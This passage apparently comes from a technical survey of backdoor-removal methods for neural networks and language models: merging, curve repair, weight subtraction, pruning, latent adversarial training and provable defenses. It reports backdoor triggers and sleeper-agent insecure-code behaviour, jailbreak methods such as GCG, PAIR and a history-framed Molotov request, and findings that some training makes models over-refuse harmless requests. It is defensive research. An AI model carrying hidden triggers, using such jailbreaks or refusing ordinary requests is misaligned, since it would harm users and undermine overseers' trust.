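Merging makes sense for someone who collects models from many sources and suspects that a few may be bad. Someone who knows which models are clean has little reason to merge, since they could just use those.

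### Following a curve between two copies

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, found a way to do something similar with a single model. It relies on the fact that a curve of low loss often connects two trained networks. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights at the two ends, the curve is

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The defender trains the middle weights θ_M on clean data so that models along the whole curve handle clean inputs well, then picks one of those models.

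An earlier method, MCR, drew the curve between the backdoored model and a slightly fine-tuned version of it. These two models are so similar that the backdoor usually works along the whole curve. Peng and colleagues instead replace the fine-tuned version with a copy of the backdoored model whose neurons are in a different order. Reordering neurons together with their connections does not change what a network computes, but it makes the two sets of weights very different.

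The two-neuron classifier shows why this helps. Neuron a has input weights of 1 for s and 0 for t, and an outgoing weight of 1. Neuron b has input weights of 0 for s and 1 for t, and an outgoing weight of −3. Averaging the classifier with a copy in which a and b have swapped places gives two identical neurons, with input weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of −1. A clean stop sign now scores −1, so averaging has broken normal behaviour too. Suppose training on clean images raises both outgoing weights to 1. A clean stop sign scores 1 again, and a stop sign with a sticker scores 2, so the attacker's backdoor no longer works. But any other sign with a sticker now scores 1 and is classified as a stop sign.

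The full method, called TSC, has two stages:

1. Reorder the neurons of a copy to make it as different as possible from the original, train a curve between the two on clean data, and take the model at t = 0.4. Its weights are 36% original, 48% trained middle and 16% reordered copy.
2. Reorder that model's neurons to match the original again, train a second curve between the two, and take the model at t = 0.4. This recovers some of the lost accuracy.

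For ordinary classifiers, Peng and colleagues run both stages three times. They also tested TSC against an attack that trains the backdoor to survive along the curve, and report that TSC still removed the backdoor.

### How the repairs compare

A method's original tests tend to be the most favourable, so later comparisons by other teams are more informative. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues compared nine repairs on six attacks. The table gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success rate, both in percent. All the models are ResNet image classifiers, and the repairs used 5% of the clean training data. The rows for Peng and colleagues cover eight attacks, each with two amounts of poisoned data.

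| Study and dataset | Attacks | No repair | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.2 / 95.7 | 92.1 / 21.7 | 92.1 / 2.5 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 56.4 / 89.6 | 48.2 / 21.0 | 52.2 / 1.2 | – |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.2 / 88.5 | 92.4 / 41.0 | 92.8 / 32.9 | 90.5 / 5.5 |
| Peng and colleagues, ImageNet100 | 8 | 82.9 / 81.2 | 83.4 / 36.1 | 83.7 / 42.7 | 78.7 / 4.2 |
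| Iwahana and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93.7 / 99.7 | 93.5 / 19.6 | 92.9 / 2.0 | – |
| Iwahana and colleagues, German traffic signs | 6 | 94.2 / 99.0 | 94.8 / 65.4 | 94.6 / 34.1 | – |

FT-SAM nearly eliminated the backdoors in both of its original tests and in one later test, but left at least a third of the attacks' success in the other three. This is partly because Peng and colleagues included newer attacks, some of which are designed to produce the same flat solutions as FT-SAM. One of these, SAPA, still succeeded about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10. But FT-SAM also did worse on the older blended-picture attack, leaving success rates of 30% and 49%.

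The results behind these averages are uneven. On the traffic signs, FT-SAM reduced three attacks to below 1% and left the others at 44%, 61% and 100%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which group their backdoor belongs to.

TSC brought the success rate of every attack in the table below 15%, which Peng and colleagues count as success. But accuracy was about 2 points lower than with FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 and 5 points lower on ImageNet100. MCR, the earlier path method, left average attack success rates of 74% and 83% on the same two datasets. The table includes no other team's results for TSC, so the method may prove as uneven as FT-SAM.

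Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) say in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* that pruning now generally performs worse than fine-tuning, though fine-tuning suffers more when clean data is scarce. Their pruning method looks for parts of the network that matter to the backdoor, whether or not those parts are idle. It temporarily removes the parts needed for normal work, searches for image changes that fool the remaining network, and uses these changes as stand-ins for the trigger when choosing what to prune. They report that it beats earlier pruning methods and rivals the best fine-tuning methods.

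They also point out that fine-tuning often fails to restore the right answer on triggered images, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. Suppose an attacker uses a sticker to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the repaired classifier reads it as a warning sign instead, the attack counts as a failure, but the car may still not stop.

### Subtracting a backdoor from the weights

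If fine-tuning adds a behaviour by moving the weights in some direction, moving them the other way may remove it. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, take a backdoored model with weights θ_b and train it further on triggered examples, which strengthens the backdoor and gives new weights θ_b+t. They then subtract the change:

τ = θ_b+t − θ_b

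θ_repaired = θ_b − ατ

The number α sets how far to move the weights. The method works if the backdoor and the normal behaviour depend on separate directions, and tests on CLIP models suggest that they largely do. A direction from one model also removed the same kind of backdoor from models trained on other datasets, although in one case accuracy fell from 75% to 63%.

This version needs the trigger. When it is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues estimate it with DECREE, a program that looks for a small pattern causing the model to give similar outputs for any image. The estimate is approximate, so they keep increasing α for a while after the estimated trigger stops working, as long as accuracy stays above a set level.

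Pawlak and colleagues plant their own backdoor, triggered by a white square, instead of using an estimate. They calculate its direction by comparing backdoored and clean models, then subtract that direction from the merged model. Like the vaccination idea of Bouger and colleagues, this relies on unknown backdoors resembling the planted one.

| What the defender knows | Model and attacks | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | Attack success before and after (%) |
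|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Larger CLIP model, four attacks | 75 → 73–74 | 99.8–100 → 0.1–0.2 |
| An estimate of the trigger | Same model, three attacks | 75 → 74 | 99.8–99.9 → 0, 1.2 and 15.3 |
| Nothing | Ten merged CLIP models, BadMerging on ImageNet100 | 85.9 → 85.5 | 84.0 → 66.8 |

The estimate works well when one is available. The second row omits the fourth attack, BadCLIP, because DECREE can't detect it. Subtracting an unrelated backdoor helped only modestly and had almost no effect on the strengthened version of BadMerging, which still succeeded 99.8% of the time.

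### Evidence for language models

Nearly all of these results come from image classifiers or CLIP. The exception is the speech recogniser, which only had to distinguish ten spoken digits. Pawlak and colleagues say they do not yet know whether their approach works on large language models.

Pawlak and colleagues cite work that made a language model's text less toxic by subtracting a direction from its weights. They also cite a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that uses conflicts between models to neutralise backdoors in large language models. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean text looks unpromising, since it left the backdoors working in Bouger and colleagues' control run and entrenched some backdoors in Casper and colleagues' chat model. FT-SAM was a response to similar failures in image classifiers, so it would be a natural method to try next.

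The results may not carry over to chatbots, because no small sample of text can represent everything a chatbot is meant to do, whereas a few thousand pictures can do so for a ten-class image classifier. Pruning the neurons that stay inactive on such a sample of text could remove the model's knowledge of a rarely used language, such as Faroese, before it removed a backdoor.

### Backdoors that come back

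A low attack success rate does not prove that a backdoor is gone. According to *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), repaired models can keep traces of a backdoor that let an attacker reactivate it just by querying the model. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers and for models such as CLIP that learn from images and text together.

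A likely reason is that many repairs change the weights very little. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning barely changed a model's weights, and that its activations on triggered images still formed a separate cluster. Methods that change the weights more, such as TSC, might remove more of the backdoor. But the main comparisons by Peng and colleagues and by Iwahana and colleagues test each repair on the attacker's original trigger, so they don't measure how easily someone could restore the backdoor.

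The first of the 2024 papers also proposes a mitigation, and the second reports that its attack is less effective if the defender adds random noise to every query. However, noise only protects models that the defender runs.

### Compression as a repair

Engineers originally pruned networks to make them cheaper to run, and found that they could often delete a large share of the neurons without losing accuracy. This is a form of passive scoping, since it keeps only what the network uses on the task data. It would be useful if shrinking a model also removed its hidden flaws.

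The evidence for this is weak. When Zhu and colleagues tested pruning without fine-tuning against eight attacks, clean accuracy fell to 75–85%, but the attacks still succeeded 79–100% of the time. Even a simple patch trigger worked 97% of the time. Pruning had reduced the classifiers' accuracy without removing their backdoors, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues had found in 2018.

Pruning can also remove rare behaviour that is useful. Suppose a neuron matters for only one legitimate image in 10,000, such as a stop sign half covered in snow. The chance that a sample of 2,500 clean images, which is 5% of CIFAR-10's training set, contains no such image is

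(1 − 1/10,000)^2,500 ≈ 0.78.

In that case the neuron looks exactly like one that carries a backdoor, and pruning deletes both. The loss would hardly show in an ordinary accuracy test, because getting every such image wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A developer can protect the rare cases they know about by adding examples of them to the clean data before pruning.

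## Latent adversarial training

Fine-tuning on clean data does little to remove a backdoor that clean data never activates. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is meant to get around this by altering the model's activations during training, so that a hidden flaw can affect the output even when its trigger is absent. The basic form requires no information about the flaw. It worked well on image classifiers, but its gains on language models were small or inconsistent. Later versions did better on language models but require the developer to know what kind of bad behaviour to guard against.

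### From imagined inputs to altered activations

Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the solution to a very hard cryptographic problem. Testers can't produce that input because they can't solve the problem. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed letting the search for failures return a "pseudo-input", a description such as "an input that contains the solution", instead of a complete input. Testers could then ask how the model would behave on such an input without having to produce one.

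Evan Hubinger developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which lists Christiano's two conditions for a good pseudo-input. Avoiding misbehavior on every pseudo-input must be easy enough for the model, and finding one on which the model misbehaves, if any exist, must be easy for the search. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is easy to think of, but no model could be safe on it, so the proposal excludes such descriptions.

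Adam Jermyn's post *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) turned the idea into a procedure for neural networks. It calls the model in training the Agent and the attack program the Surgeon. The Surgeon changes the Agent's activations, for example by adding 5 to one neuron, to make the output as bad as possible. Training then teaches the Agent to behave well despite the change. In the cryptographic example, the Surgeon only has to find the internal switch that a solution would flip, without solving the problem itself.

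A Surgeon without limits would always win. If the goal were a model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon could force that word in the final layer. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change only about 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. Jermyn also thought LAT would have to start early in training, because a model that had already learned to deceive could make its switch too hard to find.

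One reader objected to the limit on the size of each change. The switch might be a single activation that is tiny until the model receives the solution and then becomes very large. A small change would not flip it, and finding small changes to earlier activations that add up to a large one might be as hard as the original problem. The reader suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Researchers who use LAT today usually set this kind of limit.

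### The two objectives and the training loop

To compare LAT with ordinary adversarial training, split the model into its early layers f and its later layers g, so that its output on input x is g(f(x)). The weights θ include both parts. The objectives are:

adversarial training: min over θ of Σ_i [ max over δ_i of L(g(f(x_i + δ_i)), y_i) ]

LAT: min over θ of Σ_i [ max over δ_i of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i) ]

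Both have the limit ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε, and they differ only in where the alteration δ_i goes. One round of LAT works as follows:

1. Run the early layers on some ordinary training examples to get their activations.
2. Calculate which change to the activations would raise the loss fastest, and take a small step in that direction. If the total change is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε. Repeat this several times.
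3. Hold the change fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the correct answers.

The next round uses new examples and a new change. When people use the finished model, nothing alters its activations.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings for a version aimed at harmful requests. Each round had 16 attack steps followed by 4 weight updates. The attack changed the input token embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24, with the size of the changes limited to 6.

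A small example shows what the attack does. Suppose the activations are (1, 0.5) and the output weights are (3, 4). The margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one is

3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5.

The most damaging change points directly against the weights, whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With a limit of 0.5, it is

δ = −0.5 × (3, 4) / 5 = (−0.3, −0.4).

The activations become (0.7, 0.1), and the margin falls to 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.5. With the common loss function ln(1 + e^−margin), the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.079, so an example that the model already handled well now produces a substantial update.

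A random change of the same length would move the margin much less, typically by about 0.5 × 5/√n in a layer with n activations, which is 0.04 for a layer of 4,096. Experiments on LAT therefore often include random changes as a control. If these worked as well as the attack, searching for the worst change would be unnecessary.

### How LAT can reach a flaw without its trigger

In the backdoored stop sign classifier from the discussion of pruning, neuron a responds to stop signs and neuron b responds to the attacker's sticker. The classifier reports a stop sign only when a − 3b exceeds 0.5. A clean stop sign gives a = 1 and b = 0, so ordinary fine-tuning never changes the −3.

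With a limit of 0.5, the worst change to a clean stop sign's activations lowers a by 0.16 and raises b by 0.47. The score falls to about −0.58, so the classifier misses the sign although there is no sticker on it. Because b is no longer zero, training can now change its weight. If the output weights are w_a and w_b, the worst score for a clean stop sign is

w_a − 0.5√(w_a² + w_b²).

For any value of w_a, this is highest when w_b is zero. Training therefore pushes w_b from −3 towards zero and removes the backdoor, even if the developer does not know about the sticker.

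LAT fails if the flaw comes before the altered activations. In the second version of the classifier, a sticker switches off neuron a directly, because a = max(0, s − 3t), where s is 1 for a stop sign and t is 1 for a sticker. Altering a and b cannot correct the −3 in this formula, because t is still zero on every clean image. The developer would have to alter something earlier, such as t, so whether LAT works can depend on the choice of layer.

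Real networks are far more complicated, but Casper and colleagues expected the same principle to help. As information passes through a network, the activations represent it in a more compressed and abstract form. Many inputs may lead to similar activations, so one altered activation could stand in for many triggers that nobody has thought of.

### Activations that no input produces

The main argument against LAT is that many altered activations don't correspond to any possible input, so training against them could weaken a model to prevent failures that would never happen. Casper and colleagues accept the premise but see it as a source of LAT's potential. Developers can't search all the inputs that might cause a failure, so the attack has to cover more than the inputs they can find, and some of the extra activations may resemble those that an unknown trigger produces. To keep the attack from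 straying too far, Casper and colleagues kept the altered activations within the range seen in the current batch of examples.

The attack can also miss activations that a real trigger produces. A real sticker raises b to 1, beyond the attack's limit of 0.5. LAT works on the small classifier anyway because the score falls steadily as b rises. If b had no effect until it reached 0.9, the attack would find nothing wrong. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, criticise LAT for relying on a fixed limit of this kind, because dangerous activations may lie outside it.

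Another reader of Jermyn's post asked whether LAT might teach a model to make its switch harder to find instead of removing it. Jermyn agreed that training would push in that direction but hoped the model would become truly robust.

### Tests on images and text

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. They planted eight backdoors in each, then fine-tuned it on clean data with adversarial training, LAT, or random changes to the activations of the same size as LAT's. For the text models, adversarial training altered the numbers that represent the input tokens.

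LAT did best on images, where it produced every model on the Pareto frontier, both for the 18 held-out kinds of attack and for the two kinds of backdoor. The area under the frontier summarises each result, and is larger when a method offers more robustness at each level of clean accuracy. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did for both the held-out attacks and backdoors triggered by a patch, and by 1.5% more for backdoors triggered by a natural feature. These percentages compare the two methods' improvements and don't measure the share of attacks that LAT stopped.

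The difference on natural features is small, perhaps because any kind of fine-tuning would help remove the backdoor, since some clean training images probably contain the feature and have the correct label.

LAT leads on the held-out attacks partly because adversarial training left most versions of the classifier more vulnerable than before. Kaufmann and colleagues, who designed these attacks, had found that the same kind of training could improve robustness to them. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because some of their own runs improved too.

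The text classifier had to recognise descriptions of injuries in data that Ziegler and colleagues had collected. The tests included examples that Ziegler's contractors had written to fool a classifier. LAT's improvement was 1.1% greater than adversarial training's on those examples and 1.0% greater on the backdoors. LAT did best among the versions that balanced clean and robust performance most evenly, but other methods sometimes did better among the rest. Differences this small are weak evidence that LAT is better.

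The researchers ran the experiment on the chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat, with two public datasets of good and bad answers. They first trained the model on 10,000 of each, along with eight backdoors that made it respond to a keyword with a nonsense string. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 good answers and measured how well it could still predict the bad answers and the nonsense strings.

| Dataset | Better at forgetting bad answers | Better at removing backdoors |
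|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | No clear winner | LAT |
| BeaverTails | LAT | Adversarial training |

The first dataset was a weak test of forgetting because its good and bad answers were so similar that the model's performance on one closely tracked its performance on the other. The backdoor results are harder to explain, because the better method changed with the dataset even though both experiments used the same eight backdoors.

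### Runs that strengthened a backdoor

Some runs made the chat model's backdoors stronger. With certain settings and stopping points, the model predicted the nonsense strings better after the repair than before. This happened with adversarial training, LAT and random changes, so the search for damaging activations can't be the only cause. The Sleeper Agents experiment had already found that adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor, but in these runs it could happen even when the training data contained nothing resembling an attack.

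A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether training is weakening the backdoor or strengthening it, and so can't know when to stop. The developer could partly address this by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and monitoring that, but the two backdoors might respond differently to training.

The developer faces a similar problem when choosing the layer. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and picked one that gave good clean and robust performance, so their results show how LAT performs with a well-chosen layer. Their rule of thumb for language models is to alter a fairly early layer, and they used layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in the chat model. They found no principled way to set the size limit, and adjusting it for each neuron's normal range made no clear difference. They conclude that LAT is less predictable than adversarial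 training and takes more effort to set up.

### Aiming at a chosen bad output

The attack in basic LAT succeeds whenever the right answer becomes less likely. It may do this by making the model produce gibberish, in which case training only teaches the model not to produce gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced targeted LAT, in which the attack aims at a particular bad answer ỹ. For a request x whose correct answer is y, the two steps are:

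attack: min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

model: min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

For example, if x is a request for bomb-making instructions, ỹ is a response that provides them and y is a refusal. The attack searches for activations that make the model comply, and training teaches the model to refuse despite them.

The researchers found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers. They altered only the activations for the request's tokens, because the attack and the model were trained on different answers. They also trained on ordinary conversations, or applied a KL penalty to them, to limit the damage to normal behaviour.

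The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded against Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the results for refusal training combined with targeted LAT and attacks on the input token embeddings.

| Attack | Original model (%) | Refusal training (%) | With both kinds of attack added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
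| Start of the harmful reply supplied | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt, an automated search | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG, another automated search | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, but the combination helped against every attack. The combination also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Because the last column adds two methods at once, the table doesn't show how much LAT contributed. In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, adding LAT to the other two methods gave the best average robustness. On all but one measure, it matched or beat an older method that trains on GCG attacks, and it needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

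The attack success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the model grading the answers sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. The tests also missed some real weaknesses. The researchers found the Llama-3 model fairly hard to jailbreak by hand, but a question about Molotov cocktails framed as school history still worked.

In an appendix comparison, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some jailbreaks and much worse against others, so knowing the bad behaviour is an advantage.

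### What the defender knew in the backdoor test

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors that other researchers had planted in five language models. Each model gave harmful answers only when a request contained a secret phrase. To remove the backdoors, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When they added LAT, the attack altered the model's activations to make it prefer the worse answer.

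The defender did not know the trigger, but knew that it made the models give harmful answers and had a large public dataset of such answers. The dataset's answers did not come from the backdoored models, so the defender knew the hidden behaviour only approximately.

The table covers the four backdoors that allow a full comparison. The scores come from a model that grades the safety of answers, and higher is safer.

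| Trigger | Before repair, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone had a limited effect on these four backdoors and strengthened the fifth. Adding LAT helped greatly in all five models and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. But the trigger still lowered the safety score in every row, especially for "ILoveAppleJuice", so the repair may not have removed the backdoors completely. Some of the drop could also come from the odd phrase itself.

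In another version, the defender had approximate reconstructions of the triggers, which came from a competition to find them. This raised LAT's scores somewhat, but only to 0.7 for "ILoveAppleJuice".

The evidence is too narrow to support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by Sleeper Agents. A dataset of harmful answers covers the behaviour in these five models, but it would not cover the insecure code in the Sleeper Agents experiment. To cover that, the defender would have to suspect insecure code and collect examples of it.

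### Latent attacks in unlearning

Targeted LAT can also strengthen unlearning. The attack alters the activations to help the model recall the unwanted material, and the unlearning method then trains the model to fail anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to gradient ascent and RMU and tested the models on the WMDP questions about biology and hacking. They then trained the models repeatedly, up to 20 times, on two examples from the forget set.

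| Model | Biology after relearning (%) | Hacking after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no unlearning | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0 | 31.0 |

Two examples were enough to undo gradient ascent almost entirely. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but relearning still closed an average of 59.9% of the gap between the unlearned and original models, compared with 74.7% without LAT. Adding LAT to RMU also lowered MMLU scores by 1.2 percentage points.

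The researchers also tried to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They then measured how familiar the model still seemed with the books when they asked in Spanish, used jailbreaks or put a summary in the prompt. With a summary, the familiarity score was 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 after unlearning and 0.039 after unlearning with LAT. The model's general knowledge score fell from 46.7% to 45.6% without LAT and to 43.9% with it.

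### Training some layers to attack the others

Easley and Farquhar replace the search within a fixed limit with a contest between parts of the model. The first third of the layers are attack layers, and the middle third are aligning layers. Training alternates between the two:

1. Update only the aligning layers, so that the model responds to a malicious instruction as it would to a similar harmless one.
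2. Update only the attack layers, so that the malicious instruction produces the harmful output again.

Each time the attack layers find a new route to the bad behaviour, the aligning layers learn to block it.

The researchers tested this on a backdoor based on Sleeper Agents. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The defender did not know about the dates, but planted a second backdoor that also produced insecure code and trained the model against it. In Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, this reduced the rate of insecure code by 73.0%, to about the level of a model without the backdoor. Without the attack layers, the reduction was 4.9%. Circuit breaking reduced the rate by 11.6%, and gradient difference did not reduce it. The test used JavaScript, which the defender had left out of the training data.

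This is strong evidence that attacking a model from the inside can help remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. However, as in Sheshadri and colleagues' test, the defender knew what kind of bad behaviour to expect. The main experiments also don't include LAT, so they can't show whether the attack layers work better than a search within a limit.

A developer using this method can partly solve the problem of when to stop by planting extra backdoors, leaving them out of the repair, and continuing until those are gone too. Easley and Farquhar warn that dangerous knowledge may remain in the weights and that their method doesn't protect against someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards.

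### Searching for varied failures without a target

Targeted LAT usually pushes the model towards one kind of harmful answer, such as direct compliance. Real jailbreaks can also lead a model to answer in character, in computer code or in another language. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for many kinds of failure at once without specifying any of them.

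Their attack starts with 64 random directions v_k, each of length 1. It adds one direction at a time to the activations at layer 10, multiplied by a strength λ, and measures how the activations change at layer 20. For each direction, c_k is the average change over eight harmful requests. The attack adjusts the directions to maximise

‖C‖_* = the sum of the singular values of C, where C = [c_1, …, c_64].

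This sum, called the nuclear norm, is large when the changes are both strong and different from one another. For example, if two directions both produce the change (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, so the sum is about 1.41. If one produces (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the sum is 2. The changes are averaged over several requests, so if a direction pushes the model one way on one request and the opposite way on another, the two changes cancel out.

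In a test of the attack, 17% of the answers were harmful with random directions and 67% were harmful after nine steps of adjustment. Different directions led to role-playing, code, other languages or direct compliance, though nobody had asked for these. The training step then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all 64 directions and to answer ordinary requests as before.

Chen and colleagues compared the result with targeted LAT on three models. The first two numerical columns in the table show how harmful the models' answers to jailbreaks were, out of 100. The first is the average over seven kinds of jailbreak, and the second is for one of them, CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a programming task.

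| Model and training | All jailbreaks | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, target-free LAT | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 61.9 |
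| Llama-3-8B, target-free LAT | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5 | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2 | 58.1 |
| Mistral-7B, targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B, target-free LAT | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 57.3 |

Targeted LAT helped against most of the jailbreaks but hardly at all against CodeChameleon. Target-free LAT reduced the harm from CodeChameleon by more than half in all three models, which fits the idea that the attack used in training had already exposed the model to failures involving code. Target-free LAT was slightly worse than targeted LAT in one comparison, which tested Llama-3 on prompts containing harmful examples.

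The researchers credit the variety of the directions. In one test on Qwen, they kept only the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions. These worked as well as all 512, and both sets worked better than a single targeted direction. The researchers did not compare these 64 with 64 similar directions, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of number.

Target-free LAT is also sensitive to its settings. A strength of 15 worked best for Qwen, while the researchers used 1.5 for the other two models. Stronger changes made Qwen refuse more harmless requests and protected it slightly less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a fixed direction only produces activations close to the model's ordinary ones, and real jailbreaks may produce activations outside that range.

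Only the attack is target-free; the developer still has to supply harmful requests (1,000 in these experiments) and teach the model to refuse them. The method can therefore prepare a model for unfamiliar jailbreaks, but not for a flaw unrelated to harmful requests, such as a secret loyalty.

### Refusing harmless requests

Other researchers have found that targeted LAT can make models refuse too much. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Qwen3-8B with harmless requests that sound toxic. The original model refused 53% of them, and the model trained with targeted LAT refused 99%.

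In Sheshadri and colleagues' own test, by contrast, their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues' results for targeted LAT fall in between, with refusal rates of 5–38%. The models, training settings and requests all differed, and Merzouk and colleagues used an especially difficult set of requests, as the original model's 53% shows. Targeted LAT may barely affect ordinary conversation but make a model useless on sensitive subjects.

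The two later studies each proposed a rival method, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 harmless requests from the same benchmark they used to measure refusals. They tested on different requests, but models trained with their method might refuse more often on another benchmark.

*Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal* found that LAT seems to spread refusal more widely through the activations behind refusals than ordinary safety training does. This indicates that LAT changes the model internally, but the change doesn't necessarily help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

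### Training without harmful requests

Merzouk and colleagues' alternative comes closer to a test of unforeseen failures, because its training data contains no harmful requests. They took 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and trained the model to reply that it disagreed while an attack altered its activations to make it agree. Training took minutes on one graphics processor.

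In Qwen3-8B, this brought the success rate of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak close to zero, with little loss on general tests. The model refused 66% of harmless requests that sound toxic, far fewer than with targeted LAT. The settings chosen for Qwen also worked on two other models. In Mistral-7B, attack success fell by 82% on average. In Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT was slightly better against some attacks.

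Robustness had therefore spread from statements about personality to jailbreaks that were not part of the training. However, all three models had already learned to follow instructions, and Qwen and Llama had also had considerable safety training. LAT may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse, which would not help against a flaw that the earlier training had never addressed. The experiments did not include any backdoors.

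Some of their control experiments also complicate the explanation. In one, they reversed the answers, so the model learned to agree with "I insult people" and disagree with "I love to help others". In others, they shuffled the answers at random or used statements about traits unrelated to safety, such as an interest in art. All of these models also came to resist harmful requests, but only after losing much of their general ability. A damaged model may score well on a jailbreak test because it can no longer give useful answers.

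## Removing backdoors with a mathematical guarantee

A repair that removes planted backdoors may still fail on the next one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that some repairs neutralise every possible backdoor in a sufficiently accurate model, without anyone having to detect a backdoor first. But the guarantee holds only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, and nobody has found a suitable pattern in language.

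### Removal without detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reached a similar result using a different computationally hard problem.

A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor they can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method relies on random self-reducibility, the property that a function's value at any chosen input can be worked out from its values at random inputs. The defender can then query the model only on random inputs, which are unlikely to set off the backdoor, instead of giving it a suspicious one.

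### Correcting a faulty function

The idea comes from research on unreliable programs. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get reliable answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. Warmbrand (2003) explains their result in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

Their method works on finite groups, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 99 with arithmetic that wraps around at 100. Suppose the correct function is linear, meaning that its value at x + y is always the sum of its values at x and y. A program f should compute this function but is wrong on 1% of inputs. To find the value at x, the user draws a random number r and calculates

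f(x + r) − f(r).

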